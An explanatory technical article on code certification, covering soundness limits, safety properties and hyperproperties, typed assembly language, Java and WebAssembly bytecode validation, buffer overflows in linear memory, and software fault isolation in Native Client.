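# Which code properties can be certified cheaply, from memory safety to noninterference

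## What does it mean to certify a property of code?

Certifying code means establishing, before it runs, that it has some stated property, for example that it never touches memory outside its own region or that it always stops. Certification is needed wherever one party runs code that another party wrote. Web browsers run scripts from sites the user has never visited, and operating systems load drivers from device makers. In both cases a faulty or hostile program can damage the system around it. Code certification is part of language-based security, which Schneider, Morrisett and Harper describe in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* as the use of program analysis and program rewriting to enforce security policies.

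In the basic situation, a host receives a program from a producer it does not trust. The host has a policy stating what programs may do. *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 1999) gives the typical contents: which words of memory a program may read or write, and how much of a resource such as processor time it may use. A program on the host's side, called the checker, examines the incoming code and accepts or rejects it. The producer may also send a certificate, which is evidence that the checker can test: type annotations, loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop) or a formal proof, in which case the technique is called proof-carrying code. The certificate's origin does not matter, because a forged or mistaken certificate fails the test.

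A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects a program that has it. Grossman (2004), in *Language-Based Security*, applies the same terms to policy enforcement, which is sound if it allows no violations and complete if it never flags a program that follows the policy. The host needs soundness but can tolerate incompleteness, since wrongly rejecting a program only prevents the host from using it. A soundness claim always rests on a trusted base, the set of things that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Grossman lists the hardware, the operating system, the proof-checker, programmers, system administrators and end users as candidates, and notes that a smaller base is better.

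### Why no checker is right about every program

For almost any interesting question about a program's behaviour, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish. This result goes back to *Classes of recursively enumerable sets and their decision problems* (Rice, 1953). *Rice's Theorem* (Rogaway, 2005) states it for properties that depend only on which inputs a program accepts, not on how the program is written. Such a property is nontrivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. No algorithm can decide a nontrivial property correctly for every program.

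The same limit holds for what a program does along the way, and a short argument shows why. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever writes to the boot sector of the disk. Take any program that makes no such write, and add one at the very end. The new program writes to the boot sector exactly when the old one finishes. The checker would therefore settle whether an arbitrary program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. (A real computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive search of its states would in principle give the answer, but each further bit of memory doubles the number of states.)

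Some properties of programs are decidable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives two examples: whether a program has fewer than a million states in its control logic, and whether it halts within 100 steps. A checker can decide the first by counting the states. It can decide the second by simulating the program for 100 steps on every possible sequence of the first 100 input symbols, because the program cannot read more than that in 100 steps.

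One way around the theorem is to check a stricter property that is decidable, which Hamlen and colleagues call a conservative approximation. For example, a host that requires programs to terminate eventually can accept only those that halt within 100 steps. This check is sound, but it rejects a good program that needs 101. Practical approximations, such as type systems, are less crude, but each still rejects some good programs.

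Another way is to have a tool insert a run-time check before each dangerous operation, so that nobody has to predict whether the operation would go wrong. The checks slow the program and may stop it before it finishes.

The host can also ask for a certificate. Hamlen and colleagues explain that a property no algorithm can decide for code alone may be decidable for pairs of code and proof, since the checker only has to follow a proof that someone else has found. The producer has the harder task of finding that proof. If one exists, a search through all possible proofs will eventually reach it, but if none exists, the search never ends. Many systems combine two or all three of these methods.

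### Five costs

How expensive certification is depends on which cost one has in mind, and there are at least five.

Certifying a property requires a specification, which can be hard to write even when it is short. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a policy that forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The formal version has only two states, but it captures the intention only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these may be deep inside the system. If the definition omits one, a host can check the formal policy soundly and still accept a program that sends a message after reading a file.

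A person or a tool then has to find the evidence. Appel and Felty report that a machine can construct the proof without human help if the policy is simple enough and the program comes from a compiler for a type-safe language, roughly one whose rules stop a program from treating a number as an address. Otherwise, people may have to construct the proof.

Checking code takes the host time and memory. Computability theory reveals little about how much, because it concerns only whether a procedure finishes. Hamlen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, noting that a practical mechanism must run in polynomial or even constant time and space.

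Restrictions on programs are also a drawback, whether they reject good programs or slow running ones. Checking a program before it runs does not slow it, but run-time checks usually do. Hamlen and colleagues add that run-time checks may reveal a violation very late, when the host has to undo a half-finished computation.

The last task is to establish that the checker is correct. Most researchers in the field think it is easier to write a trustworthy program that checks proofs than one that finds them, which is a large part of the appeal of certificates. But simplifying what must be trusted can add work elsewhere. Appel and Felty moved the definition of the machine's instructions from the tool that generates the statements to prove into the policy. This made the trusted base simpler but the proofs more complicated, a trade they consider the right one.

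From here on, a property counts as cheap to certify when one policy serves all programs, no one has to work on each program by hand, and checking time grows roughly in line with the combined size of the code and the certificate. "Stay inside your region of memory" can meet the first condition because it applies equally to a spreadsheet and a video decoder, but "Return the list in sorted order" cannot. The definition doesn't count restrictions on programs or the work of making the checker correct, so a cheap property may still slow programs down or depend on a checker that took years to get right.

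### Properties of one run and of many

How much work it takes to certify a property depends a good deal on how much of a program's behaviour one must examine to see a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes each execution as a trace, an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state), and each system as the set *T* of traces it can produce. An ordinary property is a set *P* of permitted traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are permitted (*T* ⊆ *P*).

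A property *P* is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single execution and nothing later can repair it. Formally, every trace *t* outside *P* has a finite beginning *m* such that no trace that starts with *m* is in *P*. Schneider's rule about files and messages is a safety property because the first send after a read violates it. "Every request eventually gets a response" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the response may still come.

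Other requirements concern the set of executions *T* as a whole. One example is that the mean response time over all executions must stay below one second. An execution with a slow response may be acceptable if enough others are fast, so no execution can be judged by itself. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. It is a set *H* of permitted systems, and a system satisfies it if *T* ∈ *H*. The most important hyperproperty for security is noninterference, which requires that changing the secret inputs never changes the public outputs.

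Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can make it violate a hyperproperty that it previously satisfied. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it leaks the secret, although it does nothing that the original could not do. This cannot happen with an ordinary property, because if all of a system's runs are permitted, the runs that remain after some are removed are permitted too.

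### What a monitor can enforce, and what rewriting adds

A host that cannot decide a question in advance might instead watch the program and stop it in time. Schneider worked out the limits of this approach for a monitor that has access only to the steps taken so far and can only respond by terminating the program. Such a monitor must evaluate each execution by itself. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it also rejects every continuation, since the program might have stopped there. And it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together these conditions describe safety properties, so such a monitor can enforce only those.

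A monitor cannot enforce an information flow policy itself, because the policy depends on what would have happened in other runs. It can still enforce a stricter policy that rules out a leak. For example, "no send after a file read" keeps the file's contents from leaving in a message by blocking every later message, including those unrelated to the file.

Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor that halts the program. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after the program halts. It can enforce the rule if the limit is measured in execution steps instead of seconds.

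Hamlen and colleagues found further exceptions. In one, a service lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. The policy is that such announcements must be true. A monitor can detect a false one only when the program uses the resource again, and by then two programs may hold it. To stop the violation in time, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will use the resource again, which no algorithm can always do.

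They also compared monitoring with the two other approaches, checking a program before it runs and rewriting it. They define a rewriter as a method that turns every program *M* into a program *R*(*M*) that obeys the policy and behaves equivalently to *M* if *M* already obeyed it. Monitoring can be done this way, by placing the monitor's tests inside the program. The table gives four of their examples. "Yes" means that the method can enforce the policy exactly, without interfering with programs that comply.

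| Policy | Checking before the run | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | no | no | no |

The "no" for the boot sector rules out an exact check of programs in advance, but a conservative check is still possible.

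In the secret file row, deciding whether a program complies requires comparing its behaviour with and without the file. Neither a checker nor a monitor can do this, because the comparison involves two runs. The rewriter avoids the comparison by changing the operation that lists the directory so that the listing omits the file. A program that would have reacted to the file no longer can, and one that would have ignored it behaves as before. This works because the program doesn't need the file, but a program that must read a secret to do its job is a harder case.

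### A password comparison

The following function is of that harder kind. It compares a guess with a stored password of *n* bytes and exits at the first mismatch.

```c
int check(const unsigned char *guess,
          const unsigned char *password, int n)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (guess[i] != password[i])
            return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

A host that receives these few lines from a stranger can ask four different things about them.

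The requirement that a function stay in bounds has a weak and a strong reading. Memory isolation requires only that every access stay inside one region given to the program. Memory safety requires that every access go to an object the program is entitled to use, within that object's bounds and lifetime. If the guess and the password are adjacent in the same region, a read that runs past the end of one into the other violates memory safety but doesn't violate memory isolation. Appel and Felty's imaginary machine illustrates the same difference. Its policy makes addresses from 50 up readable and addresses from 100 up writable. A program can obey this policy and still overwrite a field of a record that it needs later. To rule this out, Appel and Felty have to track which addresses are in use and what type of value each record holds. Both readings are safety properties, since a bad access happens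 at a definite point in one run.

The function is functionally correct if it returns 1 when all *n* bytes agree and 0 otherwise. This specification applies only to this function, so the host will need a different one for the next program it receives.

A password checker has to reveal whether the password is correct, as *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) points out, so a rule that the secret may never influence the output would exclude every working one. The policy must therefore name an exception, called a declassification, and the host wants to know whether the program reveals anything beyond it. Checking this requires comparing runs that have the same guess but different passwords.

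A program's running time can reveal information about a secret. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a loop that counts a secret number down to zero. The public output is the same for every secret, but the loop takes longer for a larger one, so whether the program is acceptable depends on whether the adversary can measure time. For the password function, the question is whether someone who times the call learns more than someone who sees only the 0 or the 1.

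## How can one pass over a program prove it type-safe?

A program is type-safe if it applies every operation to values of the right kind. It adds only numbers, follows only pointers and jumps only to labels, never to a number it has just computed. Ordinary machine code isn't guaranteed to be type-safe, because the processor treats every value as a string of bits and will use any of them as an address. A checker has to establish type safety for every path through the program, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths. Typed assembly language, newer Java bytecode and WebAssembly avoid checking each path separately by attaching types to the places where paths meet, so the checker needs to look at each instruction only once.

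### Checking a jump in typed assembly language

In *From System F to Typed Assembly Language*, Morrisett, Walker and colleagues (1998) presented typed assembly language and a translation into it from System F, a small functional language. Typed assembly language resembles ordinary processor instructions, but every label (a place the program can jump to) has a list of the types that the registers must hold on arrival.

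Morrisett explains the idea in a later textbook chapter, *Typed Assembly Language*, using a reduced version that has only registers, additions and jumps. The following program, adapted from his example, multiplies `r1` by `r2`, leaves the result in `r3` and returns to the address in `r4`. The `if` instruction jumps when its register holds zero.

```
start:   r3 := 0
         jump again
again:   if r1 jump finish
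         r3 := r3 + r2
         r1 := r1 + -1
         jump again
finish:  jump r4
```

All three labels require the same register types: integers in `r1`, `r2` and `r3`, and a label in `r4`. When the checker reaches the code at `again`, it assumes the registers have these types and checks each instruction in turn. Both additions take integers and produce integers. At `jump again`, the checker compares the registers' current types with those `again` requires. The last column below shows the same comparison after the producer inserted `r2 := finish` just before the jump.

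| Register | Required at `again` | Held at `jump again` | Held after `r2 := finish` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r1` | integer | integer | integer |
| `r2` | integer | integer | label |
| `r3` | integer | integer | integer |
| `r4` | label | label | label |
| Result | | accepted | rejected |

The rejection is justified because on the next iteration the program would try to add a label to an integer. The checker also rejects the program if its last instruction is `jump r1`, since `r1` holds an integer and a program may jump only to labels.

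The reduced version requires the two lists to match exactly. The original system only requires the target's list to be a subset of the current one, so that list can omit registers the program no longer needs. Perconti explains this in *From System F to Typed Assembly Language*, lecture notes named after the paper.

The checker can rely on the list at `again` while it is still checking the code there, without circularity, because the argument covers one stretch of code at a time. If the registers match the list when execution reaches a label, the code that follows cannot go wrong before the next jump, and at that jump the registers match the next label's list. The same reasoning then applies to the next stretch, however many times the loop repeats.

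The code at the return address in `r4` has its own list, which must give a type for `r4`. But `r4` still holds the return address when the program jumps there, so the list would have to contain itself. Morrisett avoids this with a type variable, which stands for any type. A type variable can also guarantee that a procedure preserves a register. Suppose `r5` holds a value of unknown type on entry, and the return address requires a value of that same type in `r5`. The procedure then has to restore the original value, because it cannot make another value of that type.

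Memory is harder to check than registers, because two registers may point to the same word. Suppose `r1` and `r2` each point to a word that holds a label. The program stores 0 through `r1`, loads a word through `r2` and jumps to it. This is harmless if the pointers differ, but if they are equal the program jumps to 0, and no checker can always tell whether they are equal. Morrisett therefore distinguishes shared pointers from unique ones. A program may copy a shared pointer but may never change the type of the data it points to, so storing 0 through a shared `r1` is an error. To change that type, the program needs a unique pointer, which it may not copy. Unique pointers let a program allocate a record and fill it in piece by piece before sharing it.

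The certificate here consists of the type lists. Morrisett points out that a producer can omit some of them, since the checker can reconstruct them if it has at least one list in each loop and one for every label that the program moves into a register. This saves space, which matters because the types can take up more room than the code, but it also makes the checker more complicated and so harder to trust.

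The compiler produces these lists, so nobody has to write them by hand. A programmer writes in a type-safe language such as Java or ML and corrects the program until it passes the compiler's type check, a process Morrisett compares to interactive theorem proving. The compiler then translates the types along with the code at every stage. Morrisett, Crary and colleagues showed in *TALx86* that this approach also works for real processors by applying it to a relatively complete fragment of Intel's 32-bit instruction set.

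### Java before and after stack maps

Java compilers produce bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine that keeps values on a stack and in numbered registers. Web browsers used to download small Java programs as bytecode, and an attacker could write bytecode that no Java compiler would produce. The virtual machine therefore has to check the bytecode.

Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* describes the first checking algorithm, which Gosling and Yellin developed at Sun, which created Java. The algorithm runs the program on types instead of values. For an integer addition, it checks that the top two stack entries are both `int` and replaces them with one `int`. It checks each method separately, using the declared types of other methods instead of following calls into them.

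One pass is enough for code without branches. Where two paths meet, a register may hold different types depending on the path, so the checker gives it a type that covers both, their closest common ancestor in the class hierarchy. For example, suppose classes D and E both extend class C, and a loop begins with a D in register 0 and replaces it with an E before jumping back. The checker then gives register 0 type C at the start of the loop.

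1. The checker goes through the loop with D in register 0.
2. At the jump back, it finds E. The closest common ancestor of D and E is C, so it changes the type at the start of the loop to C.
3. It goes through the loop again with C. If the loop uses a field that only D has, the checker now rejects the program, although the first pass succeeded. If the field belongs to C, the second pass succeeds and changes nothing, so the checker is finished.

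The checker keeps a list of instructions whose incoming types have changed and rechecks them until the list is empty. The types have then reached a fixed point, meaning another pass would change nothing. The process always ends, because every change moves a type up the hierarchy and no type can move up forever. But the checker may visit the same instruction several times, and it must store the types at every branch target.

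Two classes may also have no single closest common ancestor. A Java class can implement several interfaces, which list methods that the class must provide. If two classes both implement interfaces I and J, they have two common ancestors, and neither is closer than the other. Leroy describes two solutions. The checker can work with sets of types, or it can add an artificial type that stands for "both I and J".

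Newer Java programs include the types the checker should expect. Oracle's *The class File Format*, part of the Java virtual machine specification, requires files from version 50.0 onwards to pass a check against a stack map. The map is meant to have a frame for the start of each basic block, a stretch of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. Each frame gives the type of every stack entry and register at that point.

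In the example, the frame at the start of the loop would give register 0 the type C. The checker reaches the loop with a D in that register, which is allowed because D is a subtype of C, and checks the body once. At the jump back, the register holds an E, which is also a subtype of C, so the checker accepts the program. If the producer writes D in the frame instead, the check fails at the jump back because E is not a subtype of D.

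Eva and Kristoffer Rose proposed this kind of annotation. Klein and Nipkow formalised a variant in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved it sound and complete (*Verified lightweight bytecode verification*, 2001). Leroy instead transformed programs before loading them onto a smart card, which made the checker simple enough to fit on the card (*Bytecode verification on Java smart cards*, 2002).

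Switching to stack maps caused trouble because many tools modify bytecode after compilation. If a tool does not update the frames, the new check may reject a safe program. Oracle's specification therefore lets virtual machines fall back on the old method, which is slower, but only for version 50.0 files. Oracle is still extending the newer method. Under a draft revised in July (Oracle, 2026), the checker would also track a list of fields that a program has not yet set.

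### How WebAssembly avoids stack maps

WebAssembly is a low-level language that browsers run alongside JavaScript. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, Watt (2018) expected most WebAssembly code to come from C and C++ compilers. Before a program, called a module, can run, it must pass a check that the specification calls validation.

WebAssembly does not need stack maps because it restricts jumps. A program groups its instructions into nested blocks, loops and conditionals, and a branch can only target one that encloses it. Each has a block type, which gives the types of the values it takes from the stack and of those it leaves there. A branch to a loop restarts it, so the stack must hold the values the loop takes, while a branch to a block or conditional exits it and needs the values it leaves. The block type comes at the start, so the checker has always read it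 before reaching a branch that depends on it.

WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm*, an appendix to the specification, gives the checker in pseudocode. It reads the instructions in the order in which they occur in the file, so an engine can check a program while decoding it. The algorithm maintains three stacks:

- The value stack holds the types of the values that will be on the program's own stack at this point.
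- The control stack has one entry, called a frame, for each block that is currently open. The frame records the kind of block, its type, the height of the value stack when the block opened, and whether the rest of the block is unreachable.
- The initialisation stack records which local variables the function has set, for variables that have no default value. Numbers start at zero, so they need no such record.

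When a block opens, the checker removes the block's inputs from the value stack, adds a frame to the control stack that records the value stack's current height, and puts the inputs back. Instructions inside the block may not remove values from below that height. When the block ends, the checker removes the block's expected results and confirms that the value stack is back at the recorded height. It then removes the frame and puts the results back on the value stack.

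Code after an unconditional branch never runs, but the checker still has to check it. It empties the value stack down to the height at which the block began and marks the rest of the block as unreachable. If a later instruction in the block needs a value when none is left, it receives a special type, `Bot`, which matches every other type. An integer addition that follows a branch and a single integer constant is valid, because `Bot` stands in for the missing number. But if the program puts an integer and then a floating-point number on the stack before the addition, the checker rejects it, as Watt illustrates, even though the program is harmless because the addition could never run. The algorithm is complete with respect to WebAssembly's typing rules, but the rules exclude some safe programs like this one.

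### Validating the password loop

The password function reads one byte of the guess and one byte of the stored password, and returns 0 if they differ. The table shows a hand translation of that step into WebAssembly and what the checker does with it. The pointers `guess` and `password` and the counter `i` are local variables of type `i32`, a 32-bit integer. The surrounding loop has an empty block type, so it takes no values and leaves none. The value stack starts empty.

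| Instruction | What the checker does | Value stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `local.get $guess` | adds the variable's type | `i32` |
| `local.get $i` | adds the variable's type | `i32 i32` |
| `i32.add` | removes two `i32`, adds one | `i32` |
| `i32.load8_u` | removes the address, adds the loaded byte | `i32` |
| `local.get $password` | adds the variable's type | `i32 i32` |
| `local.get $i` | adds the variable's type | `i32 i32 i32` |
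| `i32.add` | removes two `i32`, adds one | `i32 i32` |
| `i32.load8_u` | removes the address, adds the loaded byte | `i32 i32` |
| `i32.ne` | removes two `i32`, adds the result of the comparison | `i32` |
| `if` | removes the condition, opens a block with an empty type | empty |
| `i32.const 0` | adds the constant's type | `i32` |
| `return` | removes the function's result, marks the rest as unreachable | empty |
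| `end` | confirms that the stack is at its recorded height, closes the block | empty |

The pseudocode covers a representative selection of instructions. It omits memory loads, but the checker handles them the same way and also confirms that the module has a memory to load from.

If the producer leaves out the second `local.get`, the first `i32.add` has only one operand, so the checker rejects the module. If the producer leaves out the second `i32.load8_u` instead, the function makes a meaningless comparison between a byte of the guess and an address, but the module passes because WebAssembly gives both the same type. Typed assembly language gives numbers and pointers different types.

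The checker also doesn't determine the value of `guess + i`. It establishes only that the address is a 32-bit integer. The types don't specify whether the address lies within the module's memory, let alone within the guess.

### Does validation take linear time?

The WebAssembly specification states only that its validation algorithm makes a single pass. People often say that validation takes linear time, meaning that a module twice as long takes twice as long to check, but a single pass doesn't guarantee this because some instructions take much longer to check than others.

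The clearest case is `br_table`, which chooses between several branch targets according to a number, like a `switch` statement in C. For each target in the list, the algorithm removes all the values that the target requires, checks their types and puts them back. If a block type lists 1,000 values and a `br_table` lists 1,000 targets with that type, the type and the table take up about 1,000 bytes each, but the algorithm has to make a million comparisons. Doubling both lengths doubles the module's size and quadruples the number of comparisons. A long series of conditional branches has a similar effect, since each branch takes only a few bytes but requires the algorithm to go through all the values that its target needs.

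WebAssembly's algorithm also assumes that the types are already in a standard form, so that it can compare two of them in constant time. Converting them to that form is a separate step, and a statement about the pass alone excludes the computation this step requires.

The number of checking steps is therefore at most roughly proportional to the number of instructions and branch targets, multiplied by the length of the longest type. Types in ordinary compiled code are short, so checking time is roughly linear in the size of the code. An engine can guarantee this for all modules by limiting the length of types. Without a limit, a hostile producer can write a small module that takes disproportionately long to check.

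### What the soundness theorem guarantees

A checker that follows the typing rules is useful only if the rules really do prevent errors. For WebAssembly, this is a mathematical claim about two sets of rules in the specification: the typing rules, and the execution rules, which describe how a program runs step by step. A configuration is a snapshot of a running program, consisting of its memory and other stored data, its local variables and the instructions that remain. Its type is the list of types of the values it will leave when it finishes. Soundness has two parts, which Watt states as follows:

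- **Preservation:** if a configuration has type *t* and takes a step, the resulting configuration also has type *t*.
- **Progress:** if a configuration has type *t*, then it has finished with a list of values, or it has trapped, or it can take another step.

In WebAssembly, a trap stops a program after an error such as division by zero. Preservation ensures that progress applies again after every step, so a valid program never reaches a state where the rules define no next step, though it may run forever.

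The designers of WebAssembly had claimed both properties, but no proof was available until Watt produced one in Isabelle. The whole development came to about 11,000 lines, of which some 700 stated the specification itself. To complete the proof, he had to get the specification's authors to correct several mistakes. The most significant were these:

- A trap is supposed to end the whole program, however deeply nested the instruction that caused it. Under the draft rules, execution could get stuck before the trap had reached the outermost level, which violated progress.
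- The typing rule for `return` was wrong, so a program could contain a `return` outside any function call and still count as valid.
- The host can supply functions for the module to call, and the specification lists conditions that these must meet. The conditions were too weak, so a host function could obey all of them and still make a valid program crash. The authors rewrote that part of the specification entirely.

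The mistake about `return` shows that checking the checker against the specification is not enough. A checker that followed the draft exactly would have accepted a program the designers meant to reject.

Watt also wrote a one-pass checker and proved that it accepts exactly the programs that the typing rules allow. His model doesn't cover decoding the binary file, linking a module to its imports, or allocating its memory. The theorem also applies only to WebAssembly as specified, so it doesn't rule out a browser's compiler translating a valid module into the wrong machine code.

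### What is left for run time

Validation settles some questions for good and leaves others until the program runs.

| | Settled by validation | Tested during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | every operand has the right type | division by zero |
| Local variables | the variable exists and has a value | nothing |
| Branches | the target is a surrounding block and the stack holds the values it needs | nothing |
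| Direct calls | the function exists and receives arguments of the right types | nothing specific to the function |
| Indirect calls | the arguments have the types that the instruction names | whether the chosen function exists and has the type that the instruction names |
| Memory | the module has a memory | whether the address lies inside it |

In an indirect call, the program picks a function from a table by number, and it may have computed that number. The program can call outside functions only if the host has supplied them as imports or put them in such a table. The engine also has to limit how deeply calls can nest, and a program that exceeds the limit stops with an error.

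Java divides the work in much the same way. Leroy emphasises that many crucial checks remain for run time, including those for null pointers and array bounds. But every Java array is a separate object with its own length, so a program that reads past the end of the guess stops immediately, even if the password comes next in memory. WebAssembly's main memory, called linear memory, is one long array of bytes. The engine compares each address with the length of the whole array, so it doesn't detect an access that strays from the guess into the password.

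### Why a buffer overflow survives validation

WebAssembly's *Type Soundness*, another appendix to the specification, describes the language as memory-safe, by which it means that a program can access only locations it has explicitly defined. These include every location in linear memory, so for linear memory the guarantee amounts to memory isolation. WebAssembly does not track that a C program treats bytes 1000 to 1015 as one object and bytes 1016 to 1031 as another.

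Suppose a C program keeps the user's guess in the first of those two ranges and a 16-byte password in the second. A function copies whatever the user types into the buffer for the guess without checking its length. An attacker types the same 16 bytes twice, for a total of 32. The first half fills the buffer and the second half overwrites the password. The guess and the password are now identical, so the password function returns 1 and lets the attacker in.

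This program never breaks a rule of WebAssembly. Each instruction receives values of the right types, and each write goes to an address inside linear memory, so validation succeeds and nothing traps. The soundness theorem still holds because it doesn't guarantee that the contents of memory are valid data for the C program.

WebAssembly does limit the damage from a buffer overflow. On many processors, an attacker can take control of a program by using an overflow to overwrite a return address. In WebAssembly, an overflow in linear memory cannot reach a module's instructions, its return addresses or the variables that `local.get` reads, because these are stored elsewhere. Function pointers are only partly protected. A C compiler typically represents them as indices into the function table, and it may store these indices in linear memory. An overflow can replace one index with another, and an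 indirect call that uses it will then run a different function, provided that function has the type the call requires.

The source language or its compiler has to prevent the overflow itself, because the bounds of each object are still available at that stage. A producer can write the program in a memory-safe language or have the compiler add bounds checks for each object. Recent versions of WebAssembly also have typed structures and arrays, which are stored outside linear memory. When a program writes to a field of such a structure, validation confirms that the field exists and that the value has the right type. C code gains little from this as long as its compiler keeps its data in linear memory. If a host receives only the finished module, validation does not show whether the producer took any of these precautions.

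## How can machine code be checked for staying inside its sandbox?

A host that runs WebAssembly has to trust the compiler that turns a validated module into machine code, unless it checks the machine code itself. Ordinary machine code carries no types, so a simple checker is unlikely to establish memory safety. Memory isolation is a more realistic goal, but the checker has to verify that jumps as well as memory accesses stay within the program's region, called the sandbox. Software fault isolation makes this possible by adding instructions that keep the program's addresses in range.

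### Forcing addresses into range

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues introduced software fault isolation in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993) so that applications such as databases could safely run extension modules from other suppliers. An operating system can isolate a module by running it as a separate process, but communication between processes is slow. On one of their machines, a round trip between two processes took about 205 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary function call. With software fault isolation, the module shares the application's address space, and a call into it took 1.1 to 2.8 microseconds, depending on how many registers had to be saved.

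Each module gets one segment of memory for its code and another for its data. All addresses in a segment begin with the same upper bits, so a program can force any address into the segment by overwriting those bits. Suppose the data segment consists of all 32-bit addresses that begin with the hexadecimal digits 12. Before a store to the address in `r1`, the compiler inserts two instructions that mask the address:

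```
d := r1 AND 0x00ffffff      clear the upper bits
d := d OR 0x12000000        set them to the segment's own
store r2 at d
```

If `r1` holds `0x12004560`, the mask changes nothing. If it holds `0x99004560`, an address that belongs to the host, the store goes to `0x12004560` instead. The module can damage its own data this way, but not the host's. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that compares the upper bits and stops the program if they are wrong. It takes four instructions instead of two, but it shows a programmer where the error occurred.

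The register `d` is reserved for these sequences. Otherwise the module could put any address in it and jump straight to the store, skipping the mask. Only the inserted instructions change `d`, so it holds a valid address even when a jump skips the mask. Jumps to computed addresses get a similar mask that uses another reserved register. The checker can read the target of a fixed jump in the instruction itself, so no mask is needed there.

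The host can check a module regardless of how the compiler works. The host's checker finds every instruction that changes a reserved register and confirms that the register is valid again before the program can use it or jump elsewhere. If the compiler omitted a mask or an attacker removed one, the checker rejects the module.

Some store instructions add a small constant to the address in the register. Masking the sum would take a third instruction, so the compiler masks only the register. The host leaves the memory on both sides of the segment unmapped, so the processor stops any program that tries to access it. These guard zones are wide enough to cover the largest constant an instruction can add.

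Masking writes and jumps slowed programs by an average of 4.3%. Masking reads as well, to keep the module from seeing the host's data, raised the average to 21.8% on one machine and 17.6% on the other. In a test with the POSTGRES database, Wahbe and colleagues isolated user-added functions. Four queries that call these functions ran 1.7% to 5.7% slower. Running the functions in separate processes would have slowed the queries by an estimated 19% to 39%.

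### Instructions hidden inside other instructions

The 1993 method was designed for processors whose instructions all have the same length. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, point out that it doesn't carry over to processors like Intel's x86, whose instructions vary in length. On x86, the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. Take the five bytes `b8 cd 80 00 00`:

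| Processor starts at | Bytes it reads | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| the first byte | `b8 cd 80 00 00` | puts the number 32,973 in register `eax` |
| the second byte | `cd 80` | makes a system call on 32-bit Linux |

A naive checker that reads the code from beginning to end finds only the harmless first instruction. An attacker can have the program compute the address of that instruction's second byte and jump there. The program then makes a system call that the checker never found, perhaps to delete a file.

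Google's Native Client, a system for running machine code from websites in a browser, solved this problem with rules about where instructions may begin. McCamant and Morrisett had proposed the underlying idea. The main rules, which Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, set out for 32-bit x86, are as follows:

- No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary. The compiler fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
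- Before a jump to a computed address, the program must clear the address's five lowest bits, which makes it a multiple of 32. The checker treats the two instructions as a unit, which must fit between two boundaries.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on an instruction that the checker found when it read the code from the start. It may not land between a mask and its jump.
- The program may not contain system calls, instructions that change the segment registers, or ordinary return instructions.
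- The program may not change its own code after loading.

A masked jump through register `eax` looks like this:

```
and eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp eax
```

A return instruction reads its target address from the stack, where another thread could change the address after the program has masked it. The compiler therefore replaces each return with instructions that end in a masked jump through a register.

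These rules ensure that the processor runs only instructions that the checker has examined. The processor can reach an instruction in three ways. If it continues from the previous instruction, the next one is on the checker's list. If it jumps to a fixed address, the checker has confirmed the target. If it makes a computed jump, the target is a multiple of 32, and an instruction from the list begins there because no instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary. The attack on the five bytes above fails because the second byte could be at a multiple of 32 only if the first instruction crossed a boundary, which the rules forbid.

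On 32-bit x86, Native Client relies on the hardware to confine data accesses. Segment registers define a range of memory, and the processor checks every address against the limits of that range. The module cannot change these registers, so the addresses it reads and writes don't need to be masked.

The checker had fewer than 600 C statements and processed about 30 megabytes of code per second, so checking a module took much less time than downloading it. But even a checker this small was hard to get right. Early tests exposed critical defects, and a public contest revealed exploitable bugs.

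### What Native Client cost, and why WebAssembly replaced it

In *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, Sehr, Muth and colleagues extended Native Client to ARM and 64-bit x86. They could not rely on segments on these architectures, so the compiler had to insert instructions to confine writes.

| | 32-bit x86 | 64-bit x86 | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between boundaries | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 16 bytes |
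| What confines writes | hardware segments | a reserved base register and unmapped zones | a test before the store |
| Are reads confined? | yes | no | no |
| Average slowdown | about 5% | about 7% | about 5% |

Leaving reads unconfined was acceptable because the module ran in a separate process from the browser, so the module's address space did not contain the browser's secrets.

The measured slowdown on 64-bit x86 depends on the baseline. Native Client used 32-bit pointers even on 64-bit processors, which saved cache space, made some programs faster and so hid part of the slowdown from isolation. Sehr and colleagues therefore also compared each program with the faster of its ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit versions. The average slowdown rose to 15%, and the worst-affected program took 43% longer. On 32-bit x86, Yee and colleagues found that most of the slowdown came from aligning the code,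 which increased one program's size by more than 50%, and that the masks added little.

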